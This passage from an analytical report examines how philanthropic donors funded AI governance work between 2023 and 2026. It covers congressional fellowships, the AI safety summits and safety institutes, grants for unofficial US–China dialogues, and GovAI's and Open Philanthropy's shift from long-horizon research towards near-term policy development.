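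The case for fellowships is practical. A fellow can start within months, works for the member rather than a company, and may stay on as a permanent employee at public expense. Kosar considers privately funded fellowships broadly good for this reason. An office that turned down a fellow would probably have to rely more on lobbyists, or on an aide with six other subjects to cover, because it would be unlikely to get a neutral expert instead.

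The case against these fellowships resembles Matsakis's criticism of the think tanks. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for experts on AI and biosecurity, so offices can get free help with those subjects more easily than with, say, the effects of AI on wages. Fellows may also expect to seek their next job at think tanks with the same donors. Horizon sensibly refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes, but that rule does not exclude a donor who only wants Congress to pay more attention to AI.

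David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who pays for the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a friendly foundation to supply foreign policy staff. Disclosure would take little effort, but to be of much use it would have to name the people behind the donor-advised funds. Stretton's proposal to keep fellows away from subjects that interest their funder goes much further. Under it, an AI fellow could hardly have worked on AI, since Horizon's main early donor was interested in AI policy as a whole. Applied consistently, the rule would also stop a health foundation from paying for a doctor to advise on health bills. A narrower rule could bar fellows from working on bills that directly affect a company in which their donor holds shares.

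Public money would remove most of the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Kosar told Transformer that Congress could fund this whenever it wanted, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already. Free fellows may make it easier for Congress to postpone that decision. Zwetsloot has said that government needs this expertise permanently and in-house, and that he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

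## Grants for international governance, the summits and the safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, to build more of this expertise inside government. Britain launched its institute at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Governments paid for the institutes and hosted the summits, while existential-risk funders paid for some of the researchers who advised officials and for unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. Because many of the same people took part in all of this work, it is easy to mistake publicly funded work for work that donors funded.

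### What the four summits decided

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Hughes (2023), in *UK AI Safety Summit*, reported that the declaration committed the countries to manage these risks jointly. In the looser text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries resolved to study the risks together, but each would write its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances.

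The second day produced two practical decisions, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Participants backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of the countries and the leading AI companies also agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. Participants discussed stronger measures, such as requiring developers to prove a model is safe before deploying it, but left these for later summits.

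At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union built on the testing plan by agreeing to launch an international network of safety institutes. The institutes would align their research, standards and tests, the UK government announced. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists no leader from China. Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary promises about how they would handle dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the leaders' declaration mostly repeated what countries had said at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

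Officials at the Seoul summit had early results from tests of AI models to discuss. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* reported that several models showed knowledge of chemistry and biology similar to that of someone with a PhD. Users could get around every tested model's safeguards with basic tricks. None of the models could complete long, complex tasks without human oversight, although AI has advanced a great deal since.

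France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had set up the first two safety institutes, refused to sign.

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, moved further from the Bletchley agenda. The draft declaration in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opens with a Sanskrit phrase about the welfare and happiness of all, and says that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The final version has seven themes and sets out voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*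 (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". It reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted the declaration, while CADE counted more than 90.

The New Delhi declaration had far more supporters than the Bletchley declaration, perhaps partly because it committed them to less and because poorer countries had more to gain from an agenda about access than from one about testing a few American models. The summits had become a less useful place for funders worried mainly about catastrophe to seek agreement. The Seoul network could continue the technical work, but without China.

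### The British and American institutes

The British institute grew out of the taskforce for which the government had announced £100 million in April 2023, about six months before the Bletchley summit. The institute's job was to give the government its own capacity to test models and study their safety. Its remit ran from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI, and it was to share much of its work.

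The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a similar task but much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024, and Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to IAPS alone was larger. Both institutes relied on companies to give them access voluntarily, and neither had the power to stop a release.

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025, dropping the word "safety", which had also disappeared from the names of the summits. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute, which would focus more on crime and national security and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and concentrate on demonstrable risks,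 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both institutes continued to test models.

### The grants

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave the forum $1,167,513 in two undated grants for work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation, a general-purpose funder, has also supported the dialogues.

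Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue, in Oxford, and then founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, which handled its money and administration. It started to separate from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, and FAR.AI announced the separation in May 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Forum lists later meetings in Beijing and Venice. It dates all three meetings to 2024, but the Oxford meeting took place in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, also places it in 2023.

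In March 2025 Open Philanthropy promised Oxford University a larger grant, about $5.4 million over four years, for a technical programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics whose technical work could help people govern AI. The initiative's research had earlier received only $35,000, through another non-profit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*.

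The Oxford grant can help international negotiations only indirectly. If two governments agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want to check that the other was complying without seeing its secrets, and researchers would first have to work out how. A programme like Oxford's could do that research, but its students might equally work on domestic rules. The grant therefore counts as governance funding, though only part of it may turn out to support international work.

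In 2025, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made several smaller grants for talks about AI. The grants came from its fund for global catastrophic risks, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025).

- INHR, which arranges talks between American and Chinese experts, received $200,000 for discussions of advanced AI and of the overlap between AI and biosecurity.
- CNAS received $250,000 for a dialogue among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian participants are important because they make many of the chips, and much of the chip-making equipment, that advanced AI needs.
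- The Institute for Security and Technology received about $140,000 to plan American-Chinese talks on very advanced AI, on terms that would appeal to the Trump administration.
- The Hoover Institution received $50,000 to work with Brookings, another American think tank, on briefing officials about the results of existing American-Chinese talks.

These four grants total about $640,000, or 38% of what the fund gave that year. Founders Pledge calls itself one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks, which, if true, means the field is very small. The fund received $8.3 million in 2025 and granted only $1.7 million, so money was not its main constraint. It had received much of the money late in the year and planned to spend most of it in 2026.

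Longview Philanthropy wrote that its public fund supported discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control in 2025. The grant was one of six that year and probably modest, because the fund has granted only a little over $3.5 million since August 2022, according to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview's 2024 report on the fund lists a $50,000 grant that year to Pacific Forum, a research institute, for American-Chinese dialogues, but the entry doesn't show whether they covered AI. Longview also helped pay for a $385,000 University of Pennsylvania project on ways to reduce uncertainty between nuclear powers, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. That project covers emerging technologies and American-Chinese competition, so at most part of it is about AI.

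Excluding Packard's support, the grants above that clearly concern AI and have known amounts total about $7.2 million, three quarters of which is the Oxford grant. Less than $2 million of the total went to unofficial dialogues, even if the Safe AI Forum spent all of its Open Philanthropy money on them. The true figure is probably higher, because Longview also runs private funds whose reports go only to their donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. Talks between experts from rival powers are an obvious candidate for that kind of support.

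### How an unofficial dialogue can reach a government

Diplomats call these meetings "Track II" talks, as opposed to official negotiations. The participants are usually scientists, retired officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments, so they can discuss an idea without committing anyone to it. For example, a Chinese official who asked how both countries might verify a limit on AI training would signal much more interest in such a limit than a retired scientist who asked the same question.

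To influence policy, the participants in a dialogue must find something both sides could accept, such as a shared description of a dangerous capability or a way to report an accident, and take it to people in government who trust them. Officials then need a reason to act, which may come only years later, when a crisis occurs or negotiations begin. Founders Pledge expects the talks to help even before then, because people who already know each other can keep talking when official relations break down.

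The Hoover grant funded the second of these steps, through roundtables and briefings for American officials. The talks themselves already existed. Without such follow-up, officials may never read a sensible proposal that the participants agree on.

Berger compared the first International Dialogue on AI Safety to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear disarmament. The comparison explains what the funders hope for. But unlike nuclear weapons, the most advanced AI models are built by private companies, so scientists who reached an understanding would have to persuade those companies as well as two governments. Chinese participants may also have less freedom than American ones to disagree with their government, which would make it harder to tell whether they are exploring an idea or repeating an official position.

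It is rarely possible to show that a dialogue worked. In September 2026 the United States announced an official AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Donors had been paying for talks on similar subjects since at least 2025, and some of the officials involved may have heard the results. But both governments had their own reasons to want such a channel. As with RAND and the executive order, dated drafts would be better evidence of influence than the sequence of events. Founders Pledge calls INHR's talks one of the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of these risks, but offers no measured result to support this.

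### Which came first

The table compares the dates of grants with those of the summits. It includes two earlier grants from Open Philanthropy that paid for international research or for an organisation that advised on the Bletchley summit.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie Endowment, for research on international AI governance | March 2022 | $0.60 million | 20 months before Bletchley |
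| GovAI, for general support | May 2023 | $3 million | About six months before Bletchley |
| Pacific Forum | 2024 | $0.05 million | After Bletchley; order relative to Seoul unknown |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | March 2025 | $5.42 million | 16 months after Bletchley and one month after Paris |
| GovAI, for general support | June 2025 | $2.8 million | 19 months after Bletchley and four months after Paris |
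| INHR, CNAS, Institute for Security and Technology, Hoover | 2025 | $0.64 million | After Seoul and before New Delhi |
| Longview's grant for talks on AI and arms control | 2025 | Unknown | After Seoul and before New Delhi |
| Safe AI Forum | Unknown | $1.17 million | Probably after Bletchley |

Heide and McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum after the Oxford dialogue, which took place shortly before the Bletchley summit, so the Forum's grants probably came after the summit. But donors may have paid for the dialogue through FAR.AI. Berger credited a grantee with contributing to the dialogue, so some support for this work came before Bletchley.

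GovAI's May 2023 grant is the clearest case of funding that arrived in time to help with the summit. Britain announced the summit in June, so the funder can't have been responding to it, although the government had already announced its taskforce in April. The grant was general support, so GovAI was free to spend it on summit work.

The Oxford grant came a month after the Paris summit, but the timing is weak evidence that the summit prompted it. Open Philanthropy usually takes months to investigate a multi-year grant, so its staff had probably begun work before the summit opened. The grant's stated purpose doesn't mention a summit. At most, the 2025 grants could be linked to the summits much more loosely, as a response to the change that began with Bletchley.

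### Staff, papers and tests

In early 2024 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to the Bletchley summit, and that its funding had played a "sometimes modest" role in the year's events across all its causes. He did not say which grantees had done what. One grantee, GovAI, which names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder, gives some details of its own role in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

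Before Bletchley, GovAI published a post on what the summit should try to achieve. It also wrote memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the department in charge of AI and spoke at the summit. It later published goals for the second summit. The interim version of Bengio's scientific report, commissioned at Bletchley, cited a paper on regulating advanced AI that GovAI researchers had helped write. In January 2024 GovAI joined a consortium that NIST set up to support the American institute.

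People also moved from grantees to the institutes. Some of GovAI's former fellows took full-time jobs at the British institute. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, head of AI safety at the American one. The center's evaluations team later became METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported that team in 2023, and Longview's public fund and its partners gave METR $220,000 that year.

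The evaluations team was also one of the first outside partners the British taskforce announced, in September 2023. The taskforce needed people who could test whether a model could act on its own, and few organisations had tried. Donors had helped fund the team's expertise before the government needed it. Their funding was separate from any government payment, and the partnership may not have involved a fee.

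This traffic gave grantees a chance to influence the summits and institutes, but GovAI's account doesn't show how much they did. GovAI was describing its own success to donors, and it didn't compare its advice with what ministers decided. Officials were also hearing from companies, universities and other governments.

### Whether the institutes replaced private money

Public funding made some philanthropic work less necessary. After 2023, donors had less reason to build new organisations to test the latest British or American models. Evaluators need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and at Bletchley the companies agreed to work with governments on such tests. Britain's first £100 million was also more than fifteen times the $7.2 million of grants above.

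This argument is weaker for the American institute, which had much less money. It also holds only if governments keep studying the risks that a donor cares about. The name changes in 2025 showed how quickly a new government or minister can alter an institute's priorities. Loss of control remained on the British agenda, but a funder could not count on that. A government office also cannot easily criticise its own minister or hold non-binding talks with foreign scientists.

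The opposite view is that the institutes created demand for grantees' work. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in 2024 that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and struggled to hire experts. GovAI expected demand for its work to keep growing and planned to hire more people to meet it. Garfinkel had an interest in saying this, but GovAI's figures fit his account. GovAI took 24 seasonal fellows in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and planned to take 37 in 2024.

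A "customer" normally pays, however, and GovAI covered its 2023 costs from donations. When officials ask for memos and donors pay the writers, more government interest increases the need for grants. The institutes might have reduced that need if they had paid full price for all their advice.

Longview's grants in Europe are a clearer example of a public process creating a need for grants. In 2024 its public fund gave $733,000 to six civil society groups that the EU had invited to help draft a code of practice for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. That was more than half of the fund's grants for the year. The groups had no budget for the drafting and needed the money urgently, and Longview thought they would be more credible if they did not depend on a single donor.

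Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI rose from $3.5 million in 2024 to at least $6.2 million in 2025, which is further evidence against the idea that the safety institutes made donors withdraw. The 2025 figure includes the June grant recorded in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). Adding that grant and the one to Oxford raises the minimum total for identified governance grants in 2025 from $14.9 million to about $23 million.

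But GovAI's growth is weak evidence that the institutes caused the increase. Known grants to it rose by 78% from 2024 to 2025, while Open Philanthropy's wider total for AI more than doubled. If demand from governments had mainly driven the increase, one might expect GovAI's funding to have grown faster than that total. The comparison is fragile, because GovAI also received support of an unknown amount in May 2025, and anything over about $1.1 million would mean its funding did grow faster.

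Competition for staff may matter more than either budget. The British institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, so it can more easily hire people trained with donors' money. When a GovAI fellow joins the institute, the government gains an expert and GovAI has to train another. Donors could regard that as a success, since one of their aims was to get good people into government, but they have to keep paying for new fellows as long as the institute keeps hiring them.

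## The move from long-horizon research to near-term policy development

Since 2023, the largest existential-risk funder has shifted its public statements and calls for applications towards policy development, though it still pays for long-horizon research. Long-horizon research studies how transformative AI may unfold and what people should aim for, without a pending decision in view. Policy development turns a goal into a proposal that a government or company could adopt now. Funders first paid GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, to do long-horizon research, but the memos GovAI wrote for British officials before the Bletchley summit were closer to policy development.

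### Two kinds of work

| | Long-horizon research | Policy development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How might transformative AI unfold, and what would a good outcome look like? | What should this government or company do? |
| Reader | Scholars, funders and people who may face a decision years later | An official, legislator or company with a decision to make |
| Deadline | Unknown | A vote, a consultation, a summit or a product release |
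| Test of success | People understand the problem better | Someone could adopt the proposal, and it would work |

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, similarly separates work that clarifies the problem from work on options and proposals, but many papers do some of both. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a forecast of how many AI models will exceed various thresholds of training computing power through 2028. Some rules apply only to models above such a threshold, and whoever sets it needs to know how many models it will cover. The forecast can help someone draft a rule, but the researchers also had to project the growth of AI training several years ahead, as they would have done with no rule in mind.

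Another GovAI report from 2025, by Luca Righetti, tried to turn tests of AI models' biological knowledge into estimates of risk. In one scenario, AI helps people with science degrees plan attacks and raises the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. Reviewers reached similar central estimates but were very uncertain. A company needs this kind of estimate to decide when to hold back a model, though the report doesn't propose a law.

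One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is by how much value each would lose if the legislature dropped its bill. A comment on the bill's third clause would lose most of its value, while Righetti's estimate would lose almost none.

### Dafoe's research agenda

The clearest statement of the long-horizon approach came from Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda that he first drafted in July 2017. He divided the field into three clusters:

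- **The technical landscape:** what AI could become able to do, how quickly, and how hard it would be to make safe.
- **AI politics:** how companies, governments and the public might compete or cooperate. This included inequality, surveillance, public opinion, and how countries could avoid or end a race to build advanced AI.
- **Ideal governance:** which values and institutions people would choose to guide the transition if they could design them freely.

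Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading AI company sees a breakthrough coming and could probably, with a big push, develop superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, hacking or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He wanted scholars to work out in advance what the company and governments would need to know. His agenda therefore prepared for decisions, but nobody could say who would make them or when. In his talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe described the deadline as "unknown, but plausibly impending".

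He deliberately gave little advice about which questions should come first. He thought a vast range of work would be useful and that researchers should specialise according to their interests and strengths. He thanked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Tallinn, among others, for their help, so funders knew this thinking well and had some part in it.

In slides from a later talk, Dafoe (2019) added policy as a fourth field and defined it as translating long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". On that view, researchers would work out the goals before the actions.

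### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

On 17 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, named measures that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He began by quoting his earlier statement that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly help, and then wrote that much had changed. Most of his ideas concerned "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. They fall into four groups:

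- **Chips and data centres:** require security features on the most advanced chips; track those chips and license large clusters of them; and create ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly, such as a power switch that is not connected to any network.
- **Frontier models:** require a licence to develop them; control their export; impose strict information security; and require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor.
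- **Research funding:** pay for specific kinds of work on alignment, interpretability and model evaluation, and for defensive information security.
- **Company law:** let developers cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust rules; require them to report certain incidents; and clarify when they are liable for harm.

Some of the ideas depended on others. For example, a government that did not track chips could not stop a developer from avoiding the other rules by using undeclared computers.

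Muehlhauser wrote that none of these ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could do more harm than good, and that as far as he knew none was ready for immediate use. He gave little of his reasoning and said that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone". He generally thought that the United States regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

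The ideas he left out show that he still worried about sign uncertainty, which had held him back in 2020. One was American subsidies for making chips. He had weakly favoured them a year earlier, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm because they could bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. He also left out new international institutions because he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to join.

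Even so, the list of twelve goals was a clear departure from 2020, when the same man had no concrete list. The goals were his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, but he ran its AI governance programme, so potential grantees had good reason to take note. He also linked to a form for people with skills, contacts or money to develop or promote the ideas, and some of his colleagues could see the answers.

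The list soon reached people outside the field when the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). Muehlhauser acknowledged that none of the ideas was original to him, and the reading list *AI policy ideas* includes similar proposals that researchers had published in 2020. Muehlhauser's list therefore marked a change in the funder's thinking more than in the field's. President Biden's executive order that October covered some of the same ground less strictly, requiring companies to report large computing clusters and test results but not to obtain a licence.

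### From a list of ideas to a call for proposals

Muehlhauser had said that none of his ideas was detailed enough to use. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy offered to pay for some of the missing detail, as *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* explained. It invited applications in six subject areas:

1. Technical AI governance, such as ways to test models or monitor computing power
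2. Policy development
3. Policies for frontier AI companies
4. International AI governance
5. Law, including liability and antitrust
6. Strategic analysis and threat modelling

Under policy development, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* asked for government policies "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers". Strategic analysis, the area closest to Dafoe's agenda, included research on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how fast it might then advance. The other five areas were mostly about rules and how to make them work.

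Open Philanthropy's examples were more mixed. It listed seven publications of the kind it might fund, including a study of trends in the computing power used to train AI, an explanation of how new abilities emerge in language models, and a paper on tort law. Applicants did not have to make government policy their main subject. But Open Philanthropy preferred research that could have important implications for strategy or policy, and it suggested that applicants ask whether any plausible result would have concrete implications. It also expected many projects to have a specific audience. Researchers working on Dafoe's questions about values would often have struggled to meet those two expectations.

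A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for a CNAS working group on military AI was well below that range. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about promising applications, so the call could lead them to fund the same subjects.

Open Philanthropy hoped to keep its call for AI governance proposals open indefinitely, but it closed on 25 January 2026, after about 18 months. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that staff would spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". The organisation expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing and would probably issue more calls.

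This decision gave Coefficient Giving more control over the agenda. Applicants to an open call choose their own questions within broad limits, which suits a funder that doesn't know what would help. To look for someone to fill a particular gap, a funder must already have a view about what is missing. But the change was one of degree, since staff had long found most of their grantees themselves, and Open Philanthropy had helped launch CSET in 2019 without a list of policy goals.

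In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. By the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving was trying to create organisations it thought should exist, although the programme it launched to do this covered AI safety in general rather than policy alone. It had also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A senior policy specialist there is well placed to learn which questions Congress will soon face, but Coefficient Giving did not say how much money he would direct or which policies he would pursue.

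By 2025 Open Philanthropy had become more willing to name such policies. In 2023 Muehlhauser had offered his list only as personal opinions. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen gave examples of policy work they found valuable, including proposals to make large developers adopt safety and security practices, such as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, and California's SB 53. They added that Open Philanthropy had funded only some of the work they listed, so it may not have funded work on either bill.

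Individual grants funded a similar mix of research and persuasion. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Responsible Innovation $3 million over two years for general support. The center promotes AI-related issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes. Another grant paid a team led by the researcher Mökander to publish papers on AI governance, hold roundtables and prepare policy briefings.

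### GovAI's output

GovAI started as an academic research group, so its annual reports are one way to check whether researchers changed their work along with the funders. The first report covers 15 months and the second covers 12.

| | January 2023 to March 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications, reports and working papers | 37 | 28 |
| Policy advice | 7 | No such heading |
| Blog posts | 10 | No such heading |
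| Opinion articles | 5 | No such heading |
| Other outputs | No such heading | 8 |
| Total | 59 | 36 |
| Publications per 12 months | About 30 | 28 |

The table shows no move towards policy between the two periods. The disappearance of "policy advice" means little, because GovAI changed its headings. One of the "other outputs" for 2025 is advice to the Department of Labor on studying how AI affects jobs, which would have fitted under the old heading.

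Judging only by title, three of the 37 earlier publications are clearly about the long run: *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* and *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* None of the 28 publications from 2025 is as clear a case, though *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* comes close. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that GovAI had already made most of the change by 2023. The difference between its 2025 research areas and Dafoe's agenda is much larger. In 2025 GovAI worked on risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, American policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation, and AI agents. Its threat models and forecasts continue Dafoe's technical cluster, and its work on jobs continues parts of his political cluster. Ideal governance has no research area of its own,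 and the closest work is a paper on how countries might share the benefits of AI.

A count of publications also misses much of the policy work. In 2025 GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of his colleagues worked on loan at the British technology department and the OECD. Others commented on AI companies' safety policies. GovAI called 2025 its most active year for this kind of engagement.

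GovAI's spending roughly tripled, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025, while the number of publications per year stayed about the same. Part of the increase paid for a new London office and training. GovAI hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025 (74 according to the director's introduction to the report), more than three times as many as in 2023. For 2026, it planned a Washington office, a course for congressional staff, and a fellowship track for people working in fields such as communications and advocacy rather than research.

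### The case for policy development

Supporters of the move can point out that governments were going to act with or without good advice. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, called good policy "an urgent need" because the technology and the legislative debate were both advancing quickly. In the ten months from June 2023, Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, four senators held nine private forums, and a group that included Senator Mitt Romney proposed a framework for extreme risks. A better plan finished in 2026 would have come too late to inform any of this work.

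Officials also lacked usable plans. GovAI wrote in its report on 2023 that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". Two of its papers were well timed. One examined the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly while the United States, Britain and the EU were debating the subject. The other considered licences and safety standards for frontier models, and witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of Congress. GovAI chose these examples itself, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone changed a vote, but neither paper would have attracted as much attention in 2019.

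Writing a detailed proposal can also reduce uncertainty about whether a policy would do more good than harm. A vague idea such as "license frontier models" is hard to assess. Once someone has chosen a threshold, named the regulator and estimated compliance costs, others can work out who would pay them and how a developer might evade the rule. Policy development can therefore produce some of the knowledge that Muehlhauser lacked in 2020.

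Open Philanthropy's call also shows how hard it is to fund policy work in time to affect a decision. It allowed about three weeks for a first response and three more for the full proposal, before an investigation that could last months. Someone who applied in July 2024 and then worked for a year would have finished in late 2025 at the earliest, two years after Biden signed his executive order and several months after Trump revoked it. Funders who want policy proposals to be ready before a vote have to pay for them well before the vote is scheduled.

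Late work can still be useful because legislatures return to old subjects. When two House members released their long draft law on advanced AI in June 2026, a proposal from 2024 could have helped their staff, but it would have needed updating because AI had changed so much since then.

### The case against it

One objection is that many proposals are premature, and a law that turns out to be flawed is much harder to withdraw than a research paper. Muehlhauser's own caveats support this objection, since a measure that might do net harm is a poor candidate for quick adoption. For instance, a government could use chips that it can monitor or shut down remotely to enforce a safety rule or to spy on its citizens, and he noted that attackers could interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

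Winter and Bullock (2026) partly answer this objection in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity to act later, and they think some policies can reduce risk with no meaningful effect on innovation. Several of Muehlhauser's ideas fit this approach, including incident reporting, chip tracking and emergency switches. He wrote in 2023 that it was more important to create the ability to slow AI progress at the most dangerous time than to slow it immediately. Licences are harder to defend this way because they constrain developers from the start.

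Another objection is that policy development relies on earlier research without producing more of it. Nobody could choose a sensible threshold for computing power until researchers had measured how fast its use in training was growing. If every researcher now drafts rules, there may be no such measurements on which to base the next ones. The gap would be hard to notice at first, because officials rarely ask for research they don't yet know they need.

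The evidence is stronger for a third objection, that topics follow the legislative calendar. In 2023 GovAI wrote about goals for the summits and answered requests for comment from American agencies. In 2025, after Trump took office, its American work covered export promotion, parts of his AI Action Plan, and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. For 2026 its risk management team expected to study how companies could comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. These are reasonable subjects, and the location of data centres affects who can regulate them. But a group that chose its subjects only by their bearing on extinction might not have given building costs in the Emirates such high priority.

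Organizations that follow the policy calendar can still build expertise before officials need it. In 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on automation and jobs, because it expected the subject to become more important. He wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 36 items that GovAI listed for 2025, including its advice to the Department of Labor.

### Long-horizon research after 2023

Funders still supported long-horizon research. Strategic analysis was one of the six areas in the 2024 call, and Berger and Oehlsen listed forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive among the work they valued in 2025. Open Philanthropy had also held a contest for essays that could change its views on AI risk. The top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking at the time.

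Epoch AI's $68 million renewal is further evidence that funders did not entirely stop supporting foundational research. It will pay for much the same measurement of AI progress that Dafoe wanted in his technical cluster.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning announced the decision to close the organization's separate Forecasting Fund and warned applicants that it would support fewer projects than planned. The request was for tools to improve human judgement in general, so the closure is only weak evidence about research on the future of AI.

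None of the six subject areas in the governance call mentioned the questions in Dafoe's third cluster, such as what values should guide a world with transformative AI or what a good future would look like. Open Philanthropy considered exceptional projects outside its list, so a strong applicant could still have proposed such work.

Funders and researchers are returning to some of Dafoe's other questions because they have become urgent. In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team, led by Claire Zabel, to plan for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years. GovAI planned to expand in 2026 into the military use of AI and the effects of automating AI research, one of the superhuman abilities in Dafoe's 2018 scenario. If the shorter forecasts are right, companies and governments may soon have to make the decisions he described, and research on those decisions will be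 as time-sensitive as research on a bill.

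## The argument that a policy window drove the money

Funders moved towards policy development while governments were paying far more attention to AI. One explanation for the growth in grants is that politicians had become willing to listen. On this view, the case for funding AI governance was much the same in 2023 as in 2020.

### Kingdon's model

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and he wanted to know why the government takes up some subjects and ignores others that look just as serious. He concluded that three processes run side by side, each largely at its own pace:

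- **Problems:** Officials notice a condition and decide that the government should do something about it. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme may draw their attention.
- **Proposals:** Specialists in universities, think tanks and government offices develop ideas, often for years before anyone in power asks. An idea is more likely to survive if it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to enough people.
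- **Politics:** Elections, changes of staff, the public mood and pressure from interest groups affect what leaders will spend time on.

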